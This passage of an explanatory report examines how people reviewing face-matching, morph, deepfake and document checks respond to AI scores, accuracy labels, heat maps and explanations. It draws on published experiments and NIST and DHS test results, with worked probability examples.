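They also suggest that a score shown alone makes people weigh the case, but adding it to a verdict makes them surer of the verdict. That would explain why the score had a more useful effect in the London experiment, and would fit Carragher and Hancock's finding that adding a score to a verdict made no significant difference. But the London and German experiments also used different algorithms, faces and shares of impostors. A fair test would show both displays to people judging the same pairs, using a system that sometimes makes mistakes.

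A percentage can also mislead because each designer chooses the scale. Kokje and colleagues subtracted FaceNet's distance measure from 1, which put the threshold at 60 per cent, so a pair at 55 per cent counted as a mismatch. Mueller and colleagues stretched their scores to put the threshold at 0.5, so a pair at 0.55 counted as a match. Neither number is the probability that the pictures show the same person, though a reviewer could easily read "55 per cent" that way.

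In another experiment, Kokje and colleagues gave 78 people three blocks of 40 pairs, in which 50, 10 or 5 per cent showed different people. Participants leaned towards "match" when mismatches were rare, as in London, but their overall accuracy did not change significantly. This is weak evidence that people cope well with rare impostors, because the 5 per cent block contained only two different-person pairs, one of which came with a wrong verdict. Someone who missed both would still have scored 95 per cent.

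### Does it help to know how accurate the system is?

Knowing how accurate the system is should help the reviewer a great deal. If a system is right 95 per cent of the time, the odds that a given verdict is correct are 19 to 1, compared with about 2.3 to 1 for a system that is right 70 per cent of the time. The reviewer should therefore need evidence from the faces that is about eight times as strong to overrule the more accurate system.

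Kokje and colleagues tested this with 94 students, who each judged four blocks of 48 face pairs. One block had no advice, and the other three showed verdicts from what the students believed were different algorithms, labelled as 95 per cent accurate, 70 per cent accurate or of unknown accuracy. All the verdicts came from FaceNet, which was right about 93 per cent of the time in each of the three blocks.

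The labels made no significant difference to the students' accuracy, though it was highest with the "unknown" label. There were signs that the 95 per cent label made students accept more wrong verdicts and the 70 per cent label made them reject more right ones, but the direct comparisons were not significant, and only 14 of the pairs had a wrong verdict. The test was also fairly easy. In the block without advice, 30 of the 94 students beat the algorithm, and the same number beat it when they had its verdicts with the 95 per cent label.

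*The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues, 2022) found similarly small effects when people had to tell real faces from AI-generated ones. Some groups saw the system's true accuracy, some saw a false figure and some saw no figure.

| System's real accuracy | Accuracy people saw | People's accuracy | Agreement with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
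| 90% | None | 63.2% | 62.8% |
| 90% | 90% | 65.2% | 65.4% |
| 90% | 60% | 62.4% | 62.4% |
| 60% | None | 60.4% | 55.8% |
| 60% | 60% | 59.6% | 55.7% |
| 60% | 90% | 60.8% | 59.6% |

A false figure that was 30 points too high or too low changed how often people agreed with the system by only three or four points. Even people who knew the system was right nine times in ten agreed with it on only about two-thirds of the faces. They would have scored 90 per cent by following every verdict.

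A single accuracy figure also hides differences between kinds of case. Half of the pairs showed Arab men and half showed white men. FaceNet made 11 of its 14 errors on the pairs of Arab men, so its accuracy was about 89 per cent on those pairs and 97 per cent on the rest. A reviewer who knew only the overall figure of 93 per cent would trust the system too much on pairs of Arab men and too little on pairs of white men. An accuracy figure for cases like the one under review would be more useful, though nobody seems to have tested whether reviewers would act on it.

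### Details about the person

Review screens often show facts that have nothing to do with the face. Stewart and Kukucka (2025) studied the effect of such facts in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, asking 149 American adults to act as examiners in two robbery cases. In each case, participants compared a picture of the robber with three candidates that a face recognition search had supposedly found. They rated how similar each candidate looked, then picked one or answered "none of them".

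In one case, the researchers randomly assigned the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. In the other, they randomly assigned each man a short piece of background information.

| Random detail | Rated similarity (1 to 7) | Share of picks |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Past convictions for similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
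| In prison when the crime happened | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Served in the Coast Guard | 3.14 | 22.6% |

The scores changed how similar people rated the faces but had no effect on whom they picked. A criminal record affected the ratings less but had a large effect on the picks. None of the six candidates was the robber, yet 74 per cent of participants picked someone in the case with scores and 57 per cent in the case with backgrounds.

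The results don't prove that a story influences people more than a number does. The faces were all white in the case with scores and all Black in the other. Most participants were white, and people find faces of another race harder to compare, so they may have relied more on the background information in the second case. Many participants also paid little attention. Only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes on six simple statements about what they had seen. That may be why a quarter of the picks still went to a man who was in prison during the robbery.

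The task was a search through several candidates, so the effect on a one-to-one check could be different. But a bank's reviewer faces a similar temptation. Suppose the screen shows a warning that the applicant's phone has turned up in earlier frauds. The warning is a good reason to look into the application, but it has no bearing on whether two photographs show the same face. If it makes the faces look less alike to the reviewer, they may record a doubtful match. The bank may then reject the applicant based on both the phone warning and the doubtful match, which would count the same fact twice.

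### Heat maps for suspected fakes

Most experiments with visual explanations have used fake faces instead of face pairs. The largest is the main experiment by Boyd and colleagues, with 1,260 people. Each person judged 18 faces without help, then 18 more with a detector's verdict, a heat map of the regions that had influenced it, or both. The fakes came from image generators that were current then but are now old.

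People got about 56 per cent of the faces right without help. A heat map did not improve this, whether they saw it alone or with the detector's verdict. The verdict alone raised accuracy to 59 per cent, or to 61 per cent when it came from detectors trained to focus on the regions people look at. The heat maps from those detectors were much closer to the regions that participants marked, but they helped no more than the others. Participants who saw both the verdict and the map agreed with the detector more often than those who saw the verdict alone, but were less accurate.

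These maps had little chance of helping. On the faces for which Boyd and colleagues report accuracy, the conventionally trained detectors were right only about half the time, and a map of where a detector focused is of little use if its answer is no better than a guess. The display may also have been hard to read, because it faded through ten different maps in ten seconds.

Later experiments disagree about whether AI help improves accuracy. A master's thesis from Brno University of Technology, *The impact of neural network visualizations on user decision making* (2025), compared three groups who judged deepfake faces with no help, with an AI score, or with a score and a heat map. The group without help reached 67 per cent on F1, a measure that counts missed cases and false alarms, and AI help produced no significant overall improvement. But in *Understanding the Role of Visual Explanations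 in Human-AI Collaborations* (2026), an experiment with a representative sample of 381 UK residents, visual explanations significantly raised accuracy and trust. Participants did not get better at knowing when to rely on the system, and still often followed wrong advice and rejected right advice.

Accuracy can rise even when people are no better at telling good advice from bad. Suppose a detector's yes-or-no verdicts are right for 80 of 100 faces, and people agree with 60 per cent of its verdicts whether they are right or wrong. They judge 56 faces correctly, by accepting 48 right verdicts and rejecting 8 wrong ones. If a heat map makes the detector look more competent, they might agree with 70 per cent of its verdicts and judge 62 faces correctly.

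Without the map: 80 × 0.6 + 20 × 0.4 = 56 correct

With the map: 80 × 0.7 + 20 × 0.3 = 62 correct

Accuracy rises by six points, but people now accept 14 of the 20 wrong verdicts instead of 12. If the detector were right only half the time, the same increase in agreement would leave accuracy at 50%, because 50 × 0.7 + 50 × 0.3 = 50. This could be why maps helped in the British experiment but not in the one by Boyd and colleagues.

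*How explainable AI affects human performance*, a systematic review of 68 user studies of saliency maps, found that the maps sometimes helped, but often had no effect and sometimes did harm. The AI's accuracy strongly affected the outcome, while the method of making the map mattered surprisingly little. Benefits were also less common when people had to judge the image, as identity reviewers mostly do, than when they had to judge the AI.

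There is even less evidence on one-to-one face comparison. Knoche and colleagues made heat maps by covering parts of a face, and planned to use them to help people with the pairs that algorithms find hardest. Their method can show only local similarities, such as a matching eyebrow, and would miss the overall shape of the face or the colour of the skin. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (November 2026), a study of how well people spot deepfake videos without AI help, concluded that controlled experiments were still needed to establish whether detector outputs and explanations improve people's performance.

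### Liking an explanation

Many studies ask people whether an explanation is clear or helpful, which is much easier than measuring whether it improves their decisions. *LayLens* (Narang, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that rewrites a detector's technical explanation in simple words and shows what the picture might have looked like before someone altered it. Fifteen people tried it on ten pictures each.

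Participants preferred the simple explanation in 65.3 per cent of cases and found that it reduced mental effort in 81.3 per cent. They perceived no significant difference in accuracy between the simple and technical explanations. Afterwards, 80 per cent felt more confident about detecting deepfakes in future. But all ten pictures were fakes, so a participant who believed every explanation would have been right every time. The study can't show whether the tool would help anyone recognise a genuine picture that the detector had wrongly flagged.

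*XPlainVerse* (2026), a large collection of real and fake images with explanations, includes a bigger comparison. Participants preferred its detailed explanations to human-written ones in 61.8 per cent of cases, and preferred the human-written ones in 30 per cent. They also thought the detailed explanations contained fewer unsupported claims, but they may have been poorly placed to judge whether the stated evidence was really there. In another part of the study, participants recognised only 46.1 per cent of the fakes as manipulated and wrongly said the same of 32.7 per cent of the real pictures, which gives a d' of about 0.35, close to guessing.

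Poletti, Ilyes and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Images*, surveyed 100 people to find out which of 16 kinds of visual explanation were clearest and closest to what people prefer. This is useful for designing a display, since reviewers can't use an explanation they can't understand. But people can like an explanation that harms their judgement. If it persuades a reviewer that a wrong verdict is right, the reviewer will probably still describe it as clear.

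### Evidence from other kinds of decision

Experiments on other tasks have tested written explanations more thoroughly. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) gave people advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. People judged whether reviews were positive and answered questions from a law-school admission test. These tasks involved text, although Boyd and colleagues describe them as visual. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

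Reading a review is very different from comparing two faces, and a face algorithm is usually much more accurate than its human reviewer. If the algorithm is right 98 times in 100, an explanation that increases agreement with every verdict will raise the reviewer's accuracy but also make the reviewer less likely to catch the two errors.

In *Engaging with AI* (2025), Chen, Luo and Sra tested people planning meals for diabetes, with 18 participants for each type of support. Their results illustrate how much wrong advice can reduce accuracy. Participants were initially right on 203 of the questions where the AI was wrong, but still right on only 109 after seeing its answer. They corrected 200 of their own mistakes when the AI was right. The paper is inconsistent about which explanations improved accuracy, so it can't be used to choose between them.

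*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. This loss tended to occur on decision tasks and when the AI alone was better than the people alone. Most modern face comparison meets both conditions. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference.

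The most encouraging result comes from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023), in which participants had to find the exit of a maze with advice from an AI. When the maze was hard, an explanation that made the advice much easier to check reduced overreliance. Explanations that were hard to follow helped less. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them more money. The paper argues that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain, which *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also describes.

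Explanations are more likely to help with documents than with faces, though this is a guess from a maze experiment. A marked route through a maze is easy to check because anyone can see whether the line crosses a wall. Some document checks are similar. If the software reports that the birth date printed on the card differs from the one in the machine-readable code, a reviewer can compare the two dates in seconds. An explanation such as "the jawlines match" is much harder to check, because the reviewer still has to compare two strangers' faces, which is the difficult task the explanation was supposed to make easier.

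*Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar idea on 233 people who checked factual claims. Some participants saw only the AI's overall answer, while others worked through the separate facts behind it, with a supporting document for each. Working through the facts helped people reject misleading advice, but it didn't improve their overall accuracy. It also made them rely on the AI less in general, which is a mistake when the AI is right. Results got worse when participants also judged how useful each document was, probably because the work became too demanding.

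Reviewers could also check a document's expiry date, printed number and security features one at a time. Facial examiners study faces in a similar way, but few reviewers have the training or time.

Software may also give separate explanations for the face and the document, which may disagree. Gong and colleagues studied a comparable situation with news claims. One explanation covered the wording of a claim, and the other covered who had made and shared it. People were more accurate with two explanations that agreed than with either one alone. When the two conflicted, people did no better than with no explanation. Some responded to the conflict by looking for more evidence, while others kept the opinion they already had.

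In an identity check, agreement between two explanations means more if they come from separate evidence, such as a valid chip signature and a close face match. A paragraph that a language model wrote to justify a high similarity score adds little separate evidence, so its agreement with the score should not make the reviewer more confident.

### What reviewers use explanations for

Whether an explanation helps depends partly on what the reviewer wants from it. A careful reviewer may use it to find evidence. She reads that the ears differ, looks at the ears and decides from what she sees. If most reviewers worked like this, explanations would help them catch the AI's wrong verdicts, because they would often look for the difference described and not find it.

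Other reviewers will already have made up their minds and will read the explanation to confirm their first impression. Their answer stays the same, but they become more certain of it. Kokje and colleagues' experiment with similarity percentages looks a lot like this, since people gave more "definitely" answers without getting better at rejecting wrong verdicts.

With 200 cases waiting, a reviewer may also use an explanation to save effort, and approve the case because the text sounds competent. This is sometimes reasonable. People in face matching experiments make many of their errors by overruling correct verdicts, and even an uninformative explanation could reduce those errors by discouraging them from overruling. But if that is the benefit, the organisation could get it more easily by not asking for a review.

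Reviewers often have to record a reason for their decision, and they can copy the software's explanation. If they do, an auditor will later find a verdict, an explanation and a reviewer's note that all agree, and may mistake them for three separate opinions when they all came from the software. The note would be better evidence of the reviewer's own judgement if the reviewer had written it before seeing the explanation.

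An organisation could learn something from its own records about whether reviewers use explanations to find evidence or to save effort, if it occasionally included test cases with a wrong verdict. Reviewers who use explanations to find evidence should catch more wrong verdicts when they have an explanation. Those who use them to save effort will decide faster and catch fewer. Notes that repeat the software's wording, especially on test cases where the wording is false, would show that reviewers were copying it.

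### What is a matching jaw worth?

An explanation can be true and still be weak evidence, as with the thick eyebrows that lookalikes share. In an invented example, a pair in the review queue has a similarity score at which half of past pairs turned out to be the same person. The explanation on the screen mentions a matching jaw, and the reviewer checks and agrees. Among pairs with this score, the jaw matches in 95 per cent of same-person pairs but also in 60 per cent of lookalike pairs.

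Odds after seeing the jaw = 1 × (95 / 60) ≈ 1.58 to 1

Chance of the same person = 1.58 / (1 + 1.58) ≈ 61%

A reviewer who felt fairly sure after reading the explanation would be overreacting.

A jaw that clearly differs would be much stronger evidence. That happens in 5 per cent of same-person pairs and 40 per cent of lookalike pairs, so the odds fall to 1 to 8, and the chance of the same person falls to about 11 per cent. For borderline pairs, a reviewer should usually pay more attention to a real difference than to a list of similarities. But a turned head or a change in weight can also make a jaw look different, and if such changes are common in a bank's pictures, far more than 5 per cent of its honest customers will have jaws that don't seem to match.

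Long explanations create another problem. Suppose the text lists five matching features, each as common as the jaw. If the features were independent, the reviewer could multiply the odds by 1.58 five times, which gives about 10 to 1, or 91 per cent. But lookalikes tend to share many features at once. Say that when the jaws match, each further feature matches in 97 per cent of same-person pairs and 90 per cent of lookalike pairs. Each one then multiplies the odds by only 97/90, or about 1.08:

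1.58 × 1.08 × 1.08 × 1.08 × 1.08 ≈ 2.1 to 1, or about 68%

The four extra features together add only seven percentage points to the 61 per cent. They make the explanation much longer and probably more persuasive, but add very little evidence.

The share of impostors in the queue matters too. If only one person in 50 is an impostor, an applicant has a 98 per cent chance of being genuine before anyone looks at the jaw. A matching jaw raises that to 98.7 per cent, which makes no practical difference. A clearly different jaw lowers it only to about 86 per cent, so a reviewer who rejected everyone with such a jaw would turn away about six genuine applicants for every impostor caught.

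At 61 per cent, the reviewer's decision should depend on F, the cost of accepting an impostor, and R, the cost of rejecting an honest customer. Accepting costs less on average only when the chance of the same person is above F / (F + R). If accepting an impostor costs four times as much as rejecting an honest customer, the threshold is 80 per cent. The matching jaw leaves the applicant well below that, and so do all five features together. The reviewer needs evidence that separates lookalikes better, such as a sharper picture, a scar that shows in both photographs, or a check that doesn't involve the face.

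## What changes when someone is trying to deceive the check?

Most lookalikes and poor photographs reach the review queue by accident, but an attacker prepares the picture or document in advance, can often try again after a failure, and may find one fake that fools both the software and the reviewer. In the largest study of morphs, which are photos that blend different people's faces, professional identity checkers were right on only 64 per cent of photo pairs. The best morph detectors do better, but where morphs are rare, almost all of a detector's warnings are about honest people.

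### Choosing the input and trying again

A published false match rate usually measures how often a system mistakes one random stranger for another. When the US Department of Homeland Security tested 16 commercial systems that match selfies to documents, it also tried impostors who were demographically similar to the person in the document. The median system's false match rate was 11 times as high with these impostors, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. Only seven of the 16 systems kept the rate acceptable. An impostor who looked for a lookalike would presumably succeed even more often.

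Repeated attempts help the attacker too. A system can meet NIST's guidelines even if 7 in 100 attempts to fool the camera succeed. At that rate, if attempts were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 52 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.93^10). In practice, a bad fake may fail every time, while an attacker who learns from each rejection will do better than the formula predicts.

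The biggest change is in how the errors of the software and the reviewer combine. In an invented example, 80 of 100 fakes are crude and 20 are careful. The software misses 5 per cent of the crude ones and 80 per cent of the careful ones, and so do the reviewers. Each therefore misses 20 of the 100. If their errors were independent, few fakes would get past both:

100 × 0.20 × 0.20 = 4

But the careful fakes tend to fool both:

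80 × 0.05 × 0.05 + 20 × 0.80 × 0.80 ≈ 13

If attackers then stop sending crude fakes, 64 of every 100 fakes will get through, even though neither the software nor the reviewers have got worse. A miss rate measured on last year's fakes can therefore be far lower than this year's.

Sending every unclear picture to a person can also help an attacker. Merino and colleagues found that untrained people are worse than algorithms at judging moderately blurred faces, so a reviewer may be easier to fool than an algorithm.

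### Why a morph fools both the guard and the gate

A morph in a passport lets two people use the same document. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* (Ngan and Grother, 2025), NIST's guidance on detecting morphs, explains that a border guard will see that the photograph resembles the traveller, and that face recognition software will compute a similarity high enough for the traveller to pass.

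A simplified example shows why the software accepts both people. Suppose their templates have a cosine similarity of 0.60 and the threshold is 0.80, so neither could use the other's passport. If the morph's template lies exactly halfway between theirs, its similarity to each of them is:

√((1 + 0.60) / 2) ≈ 0.89

Both people now pass. A real morph blends the pictures, not the templates, so its template will be only roughly halfway between theirs. Raising the threshold to 0.92 would stop this morph, but also honest travellers whose scores have fallen below 0.92 because they have aged.

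Leading developers' face recognition algorithms now fail to recognise people far less often than they did seven years ago, but they are little, if any, less vulnerable to morphs. NIST's Mei Ngan showed this at a workshop in May 2026, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*. Ngan hopes that the problem may disappear if developers learn to tell twins apart. The example above shows why that could work. If the algorithm gave the two people a similarity of 0.20 instead of 0.60, the halfway template would score about 0.77 with each of them, and neither would match.

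Biometric Update's *Bias and morphing remain challenges in face biometrics but measures are improving* reports that in 2020, several passengers on one flight got through e-gates with morphed passports before officials caught them, one thanks to an alert Polish border guard. They had paid between €15,000 and €30,000. Ngan and Grother note that the known cases came to light through ordinary border and immigration work. This shows that people can catch morphs, but the total number of cases is unknown because there is no way to count the ones they missed.

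### How many morphs do professionals spot?

*Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection* (Godage, Løvåsdal and colleagues, 2022) tested government staff from more than 40 countries. In the two-photo task, 469 of them decided whether a photograph was genuine or a morph by comparing it with a trusted live photograph, which in many pairs was taken at a border gate. For comparison, 103 students did the same task. In the one-photo task, 410 professionals judged a photograph on its own. People could zoom in, take breaks and spend as long as they liked. The table shows each group's average accuracy.

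| Line of work | People in two-photo task | Two photos | One photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face comparison experts | 44 | 72.6% | 64.6% |
| Document examiners, second line | 40 | 68.6% | 62.6% |
| Document examiners, third line | 30 | 65.7% | 61.5% |
| Border guards | 30 | 64.7% | 55.2% |
| Passport and visa case handlers | 150 | 63.5% | 56.7% |
| Identity experts | 53 | 63.1% | 57.2% |
| Document examiners, first line | 38 | 60.8% | 57.6% |
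| Students | 103 | 56.9% | – |

The table leaves out 84 people in other jobs because the paper gives them the same two averages as the border guards, probably by mistake. The overall averages suggest that the border guards' figures are the correct ones.

Face comparison experts did significantly better than the other professionals, but their scores ranged from 24 to 99.5 per cent. Twelve of the 44 scored above 90. Of the 150 passport and visa case handlers, 11 scored above 90 and about a quarter scored below 50. In the two-photo task, the length of people's training in either face comparison or document examination made no significant difference.

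These percentages are less informative than they look, because most of the pictures were morphs. For the two-photo task, the paper lists 384 pairs with a morph and 16 without, so someone who answered "morph" every time would have scored 96 per cent. In the one-photo task, 120 of the 180 pictures were morphs, so the same answer would have scored 67 per cent, more than any professional group scored. The scores therefore depend heavily on how willing people were to say "morph", and a border guard who sees almost only genuine passports may be much less willing.

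The same problem affects the study's most hopeful result. Average accuracy in the two-photo task rose from 57.5 per cent in the first hundred pairs to 69.5 per cent in the last hundred, and Godage and colleagues take this as a sign that training with many examples would help. But the improvement may have little to do with skill at spotting morphs. Participants saw their score after each hundred pairs, and the easiest way to raise it was to say "morph" more often. The same 48 faces also appeared repeatedly.

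Familiarity with morphs in particular may still matter. Godage and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Zhang and colleagues in which 14 people who knew morphs very well got 97 per cent of single photographs right, compared with 79 per cent for 42 inexperienced people. The experienced group was small, and five in six of the pictures were morphs. Telling people about morphs seems to help only a little. In a study reported in Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*, untrained people accepted just over two-thirds of evenly blended morphs as a match, and a warning about morphs improved this by only 10 per cent.

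### People against four detectors

Godage and colleagues also ran four morph detectors of the time on their pictures. The table shows the results for unretouched digital photographs.

| Judge | Photos | Morphs missed | Genuine photos called morphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFeature Difference | Two | 0% | 4.2% |
| LBP-SVM | Two | 0% | 100% |
| Professionals | Two | 39.1% | 36.6% |
| Ensemble Features | One | 30.0% | 30.0% |
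| Hybrid Features | One | 3.3% | 76.7% |
| Professionals | One | 38.4% | 45.3% |

The paper's results don't support its summary's claim that people were less accurate than all four detectors. LBP-SVM caught every morph only because it classified every photograph as a morph, and Hybrid Features came close to doing the same. Only DeepFeature Difference was clearly good enough to help a reviewer.

The error rates in the table also give a fairer picture of the professionals than accuracy alone. They correspond to a d' of only about 0.6 with two photographs and 0.4 with one. When the single photographs had been printed and scanned, as passport photographs are in many countries, people missed fewer morphs (32 per cent) but mistook 60 per cent of the genuine photographs for morphs. They may have taken the marks of printing and scanning for signs of tampering.

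### Why a second photograph helps the software

A detector that is given only the suspect photograph has to look for traces of the blending, such as odd skin texture or faults around the eyes and nostrils. Different morphing programs leave different traces, so a detector trained on morphs from one program may miss those from another. Retouching, printing and scanning can also remove traces.

In August 2025, NIST reported that the best single-photo detectors could catch up to 100 per cent of morphs, while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of genuine photographs, if they had trained on examples from the same software. On morphs from unfamiliar software, detection could fall well below 40 per cent. An attacker who can choose the software may therefore be able to reduce the chance of detection by using a program the detector has not been trained on.

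A detector that also has a trusted photograph, such as one taken at the border gate, can measure how similar the two faces are. In the earlier example, the morph scored 0.89 with each person. If two genuine photographs of one person typically score 0.95, the 0.06 shortfall suggests that part of the face belongs to someone else. The shortfall comes from the second person's features, so it doesn't depend on which program blended them. Ngan and Grother explain that these detectors usually build on face recognition technology, and that their accuracy is more consistent across kinds of morph. In NIST's results, the best ones caught between 72 and 90 per cent of morphs.

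Some morphs will still go undetected, because ageing or a new hairstyle can also lower a genuine pair's score from 0.95 to 0.89. The gap is smaller if the two people already look very alike. If their similarity is 0.80, the halfway template scores about 0.95 with each of them, the same as a genuine pair in this example. Ngan and Grother expect morphs of same-sex siblings and twins to be harder to detect for a similar reason.

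DeepFeature Difference, which compares two photographs in this way, caught every morph in the 2022 study. NIST's lower figures are a better guide to what an agency should expect, because its tests use a wider range of morphs, including some made with software that developers have never seen, and allow fewer false alarms. In the latest result reported from Ngan's talk in May 2026, one of the leading two-photo detectors caught roughly 72 per cent of morphs with one false alarm per hundred genuine photographs.

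*FATE MORPH*, the page for NIST's ongoing evaluation, lists a new track for software that tries to recover the original faces from a morph. If this worked well, the reviewer could compare the suspected second person's face with the traveller's. A recovered face would be much easier to check than a warning that the skin texture looks wrong, though the software could also generate a face that was never in the morph.

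### A thousand warnings for seven morphs

Suppose a passport office receives 100,000 applications, ten of them with morphed photographs. It uses a detector with the performance Ngan described, and assumes that it has a trusted photograph of each applicant:

Morphs flagged = 10 × 0.72 = 7.2

Genuine photographs flagged = 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

Share of warnings that are right = 7.2 / 1,007 ≈ 0.7%

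A reviewer would get about 1,007 warnings, and about seven would be for morphs. The detector is 72 times as likely to flag a morph as a genuine photograph, but morphs are so rare that about 139 in every 140 flagged applicants are honest.

The result depends on how common morphs are. Ngan and Grother write that this is unknown and hard to measure without detection software.

| Morphs in 100,000 applications | Warnings | Morphs among them | Share of warnings that are right |
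|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,007 | 7 | 0.7% |
| 100 | 1,071 | 72 | 6.7% |
| 1,000 | 1,710 | 720 | 42% |

Ngan suggests running detectors in the background at first and investigating flagged cases afterwards. This would give an agency a rough idea of which row applies to it without delaying honest applicants.

In the first row, a reviewer who handles 20 warnings a day would see about one morph every seven working days, and may never learn that it was a morph unless somebody confirms it. The reviewer would naturally come to expect warnings to be false. Clearing every flagged photograph without looking would be right 99.3 per cent of the time but would catch no morphs. Mueller and colleagues found that people leaned towards "match" when one pair in ten showed different people. Here, only one flagged photograph in 140 would be a morph.

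Taking every warning seriously doesn't work either. If reviewers judged the flagged cases as accurately as the professionals in the 2022 study judged the two-photo task, they would recognise about four of the seven morphs but also mistake about 365 honest applicants' photographs for morphs. This assumes that the reviewers' errors are unrelated to the detector's. If reviewers miss the same morphs that the detector nearly missed, the result would be a little different, but the 365 false alarms would still be the main problem.

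With odds of 139 to 1 against a morph, the evidence in the pictures has to favour a morph by more than 139 to 1 before "morph" becomes the more likely answer. Under the signal detection model, a reviewer with a d' of 0.6 will practically never see evidence that strong. One with a d' of 3 would correctly identify about three of the seven morphs and wrongly accuse about one honest person. An ordinary reviewer therefore can't settle a warning by looking harder at the same two photographs, and needs other evidence.

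The absence of a warning also changes the odds less than a reviewer might expect. The detector misses about three of the ten morphs, so an unflagged photograph has about a one in 35,000 chance of being a morph, compared with one in 10,000 before the check. The 72 per cent detection rate is an average for the morphs in NIST's test. If attackers switched to a kind of morph that this detector never catches, the detector would still produce about 1,000 warnings, all of them false.

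Setting the detector to raise fewer false alarms makes it miss more morphs. Ngan and Grother mention that e-gates could also make the face comparison slightly more lenient, so that the two systems together don't turn away too many honest travellers. The gate would then accept more ordinary impostors, who may well be more common than people with morphed passports.

### Deepfake videos

People do somewhat better with deepfake videos than with morphs, at least in experiments with well-known speakers. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, Chen and Goh (2026) showed each of 195 adults aged 21 to 40 two real and two deepfake clips of public figures. Participants correctly identified 79 per cent of the real clips and 72 per cent of the deepfakes, which gives a d' of about 1.4. They were equally confident about both, at almost 3.6 on a five-point scale, so their confidence did not reflect their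 lower accuracy on the deepfakes.

People who said they relied on the speaker's appearance, such as irregularities in the face, judged 84 per cent of the deepfakes correctly. Those who said they relied on production quality were right less than half the time, on both real and fake videos, and were overconfident. Production quality could therefore mislead reviewers in remote identity checks, where an honest applicant with a cheap phone may send a video that looks and sounds bad.

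A bank's reviewer would probably find the task harder than Chen and Goh's participants did. At least about three-quarters of the judgements in their study drew on knowledge as well as sight and sound, such as whether a politician would say such a thing. A reviewer has never met the applicant and has only a few seconds of footage of them looking into a phone.

Feedback helps people tell real videos from fake ones less than one might hope. In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, 110 people judged 40 videos from each of two older collections and learned after each answer whether the video was real or fake. They then judged the same videos again in a new order.

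| Collection | First round | Second round | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FakeAVCeleb | 63.3% | 68.0% | 27.6% |
| Deepfake Detection Challenge | 59.5% | 68.2% | 32.9% |

Each changed answer either corrected a mistake or created one, and the table shows how many did each. For FakeAVCeleb, people corrected about 44 per cent of their wrong answers and changed about 18 per cent of their right answers to wrong ones, even though they had already been told whether each video was real. The small improvement came from missing fewer fakes, as people called real videos fake as often as before. They may have remembered particular videos, which wouldn't help a reviewer with a new applicant. Across both rounds, their confidence ratings were about 12 percentage points higher than their accuracy.

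Earlier detectors had scored between 87.5 and 97.5 per cent on the same FakeAVCeleb videos, much better than people did. That advantage may not hold for new kinds of deepfake, just as single-photo morph detectors fail on morphs made with unfamiliar software. DHS plans to test this by asking each company to contribute 1,000 deepfakes that its own detector catches but other companies' detectors may miss.

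Neither of these studies gave people help from a detector. Chen and Goh cite earlier work in which AI predictions or explanations made people more accurate, but the experiments on verdicts and heat maps for fake faces had mixed results, and people often followed the detector when it was wrong. The professionals in the 2022 morph study also worked without a detector, so their results don't show whether a warning would have helped them.

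### Forged documents and remote checks

The most useful figures on forged documents come from DHS's Remote Identity Validation Rally, a series of tests of commercial software. Biometric Update's *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing* reports the results DHS gave for the three parts of a remote check in a webinar on 30 September 2026.

| Part of the check | Legitimate users who passed (median) | Attacks detected |
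|---|---|---|
| Document validation | 79% | 87% of fraudulent documents (median) |
| Liveness test | 96% | 53% of the most successful attack (median) |
| Selfie matched to document | 99% | 99.99% of impostors |

Multiplying the three pass rates gives 0.79 × 0.96 × 0.99 ≈ 0.75, which agrees with DHS's finding that about one in four legitimate users failed to complete the whole process. A bank that allowed only one attempt would therefore lose many honest customers, but every extra attempt it allows is also available to an attacker.

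The face comparison was by far the strongest part, but the impostors in the test were different people using ordinary selfies. An attacker could instead show the camera a convincing fake of the document's owner, which targets the liveness test, or put their own portrait on a forged document, which their face would then match. In both cases, the attacker can get through even if the face comparison works correctly.

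The median document system exceeded NIST's limit of one error in ten for both genuine and fraudulent documents. Of the seven systems in the 2025 document test, five accepted too many fraudulent documents and four rejected too many genuine ones, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. The system that rejected the fewest genuine documents, 0.6 per cent, accepted 13.8 per cent of fraudulent ones. Another rejected more than 97 per cent of genuine documents and still accepted over 10 per cent of fraudulent ones, so a fake was more likely to pass than a genuine document. A reviewer would be seriously mistaken to take that system's approval as reassurance.

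Liveness tests also varied in performance. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that only one of 12 systems that analysed a recording without asking the user to do anything met DHS's minimum standard for stopping attacks. That system missed 1.7 per cent of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5 per cent of genuine users. Of the six systems that required an action, one stopped every attack but rejected about 6 per cent of genuine users.

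Forged documents may give a reviewer a more manageable queue than morphs do. If ten in 1,000 applicants had a fraudulent document, the median system would stop about nine of them along with 208 honest applicants, so about one in 25 referred documents would be fake. But software may stop a fake without recognising it as one. In the next round of tests, DHS will count a fraudulent document as detected even if the system fails to process it. The company's detection rate will then include cases where a reviewer sees only an error message, which honest applicants with a scratched card or a bad camera will also get.

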